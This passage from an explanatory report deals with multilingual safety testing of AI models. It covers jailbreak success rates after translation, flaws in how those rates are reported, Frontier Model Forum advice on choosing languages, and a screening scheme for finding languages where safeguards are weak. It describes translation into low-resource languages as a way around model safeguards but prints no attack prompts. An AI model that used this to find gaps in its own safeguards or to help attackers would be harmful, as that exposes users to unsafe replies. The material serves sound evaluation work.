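Model B looks better on the first rate because its many failures in English remove the harder requests from its score. It looks worse on the second, which uses the same requests for both models. Its ordinary attack success rate after translation is also higher, at 52% compared with 30% for model A. Reports should therefore give the ordinary rates alongside any conditional rate, and should compare models on a shared set of requests.

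Subtracting the English rate from the rate in another language can also make weak models look safer than they are. Welo Data grouped the ten models by how far their unsafe rates rose outside English. The models in the group with the smallest rise, under 6 percentage points, had high unsafe rates in every language.

Migone has a commercial interest in the subject as Welo Data's vice-president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). The company, a division of the translation firm Welocalize, sells multilingual training data and advises businesses to demand multilingual audits. In its 2026 press release, it says that low-resource languages can make a harmful reply four to five times as likely. Its example is hate and discrimination, where the unsafe rate rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. This isn't a typical result, because it compares one of the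 best-protected categories in English with some of the languages with the worst results. The company puts the usual rise at up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. The October paper is more careful than the press release, and its points about broken translations and unstable rankings weaken the company's simple claim about low-resource languages.

Testing many languages also makes the worst single result hard to trust. The earlier version had about 210,000 replies, or roughly 266 per model in each language. If a model had a true unsafe rate of 30% in all 78 low-resource languages, its highest measured rate would be about 37% by chance. Results for whole language families are steadier because they combine many languages.

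### What current tests cover

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Public tests of whether models help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English.

MultiJail and the joint government exercise each cover ten languages, but they share only English, Mandarin, Korean and Swahili. Readers therefore can't compare the two average attack success rates without the results for each language.

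Broad claims can also depend on a single language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines earlier work which found that one internal direction controls refusal in all 14 languages tested. Polish, Thai and Yoruba were supposed to represent medium- and low-resource languages, but Polish and Thai have much better language technology than Yoruba. Yoruba was therefore the only clearly low-resource language tested, and its results may not be typical of other low-resource languages.

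Statistical prediction only partly makes up for not testing a language. The formula in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* helps a tester choose which prompts to try first in an untested language, but it doesn't give the attack success rate there.

### Choosing the languages

A tester can choose languages in several ways, and each suits a different question.

| Choose by | Useful for | Leaves out |
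|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Estimating how many harmful replies a service gives | Small languages that an attacker can reach with a translator |
| Resource level | Testing whether safeguards weaken where text is scarce | Failures in well-resourced languages, including English |
| Language family | Finding weaknesses that related languages share | Differences within a family, and local kinds of harm |
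| Script | Testing tokenizers and filters | Differences among languages with the same script |
| Threat | Covering languages that known hostile groups use | Unknown groups, and attackers who switch languages |

*TukaBench* combines two of these criteria with a spread of regions. Its seven African languages come from West, East and Southern Africa, belong to two language families, and each have more than 10 million speakers. This is a sensible choice for testing risks that many Africans face, but it includes no Nilo-Saharan language, and the 10-million threshold would rule out most of the languages an attacker could try.

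Choosing languages by their current number of users can also underrate those the chatbot handles badly, because people who would use it in their own language may avoid it until it improves. A company about to launch in a country needs to consider its future users there as well as its current users.

Researchers measure a language's resource level in several ways. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* lists the number of speakers, the status UNESCO gives each language and a six-level scale of the resources available for language technology. A language can rank high on one measure and low on another, as Telugu does. Testers should say which measure they used to choose languages.

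A language's family is often a poor guide to its script. Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu are all Niger-Congo languages written in Latin letters, so adding more languages like them would do little to test how a filter handles other scripts. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but use different scripts, so comparing them could help reveal a problem with script, although their vocabulary and cultural context also differ.

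For severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose test languages based on the threat. It recommends considering the number of speakers, language family, script, resource level, hostile activity in a region and the chance that attackers will seek out weaker safeguards. Because no developer can test every language in depth, the forum suggests three tiers: full evaluations for the most important languages, basic evaluations for a second group, and at least a minimum level of safety testing and targeted research for low-resource languages.

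The forum also recommends testing a wider range of languages for jailbreaks than for other tests, since attackers can use languages that have few ordinary users. This exception to the tiers is important because an attacker has good reason to try a third-tier language if only widely spoken languages are fully tested. The forum doesn't set a number of languages or a cutoff for each tier, so two developers could follow its advice and test very different languages.

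One way to cover more languages at a reasonable cost is to screen many of them briefly and study the suspicious ones in depth. Suppose a tester sends 20 prompts in each language and follows up wherever at least two succeed. If the prompts are independent, the chance of a follow-up depends on the true attack success rate:

| True rate | Chance of a follow-up |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 30% | 99% |

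Screening 78 languages this way would take 1,560 prompts, about as many as three full runs of AdvBench. It would detect almost all languages that are as weak as language D, but would miss about four in ten of those with a rate of 10%. The follow-up needs new prompts, because the first 20 were used to select the language and counting them again would bias its rate upward. Native speakers also need to check the prompts and replies, or the tester may spend most of the follow-up on languages with broken translations.

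Screening languages for severe misuse is harder because the prompts may contain dangerous details. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every added language can expose these prompts to more translators, translation services and annotation platforms, and that export controls may limit who can read them. A developer could screen languages with less sensitive requests first and give the dangerous ones only to a small group of vetted speakers. However, a model that refuses fraud requests in one language could still comply with dangerous biology requests in that language, so the most sensitive tests should also include some languages that passed the first screen.
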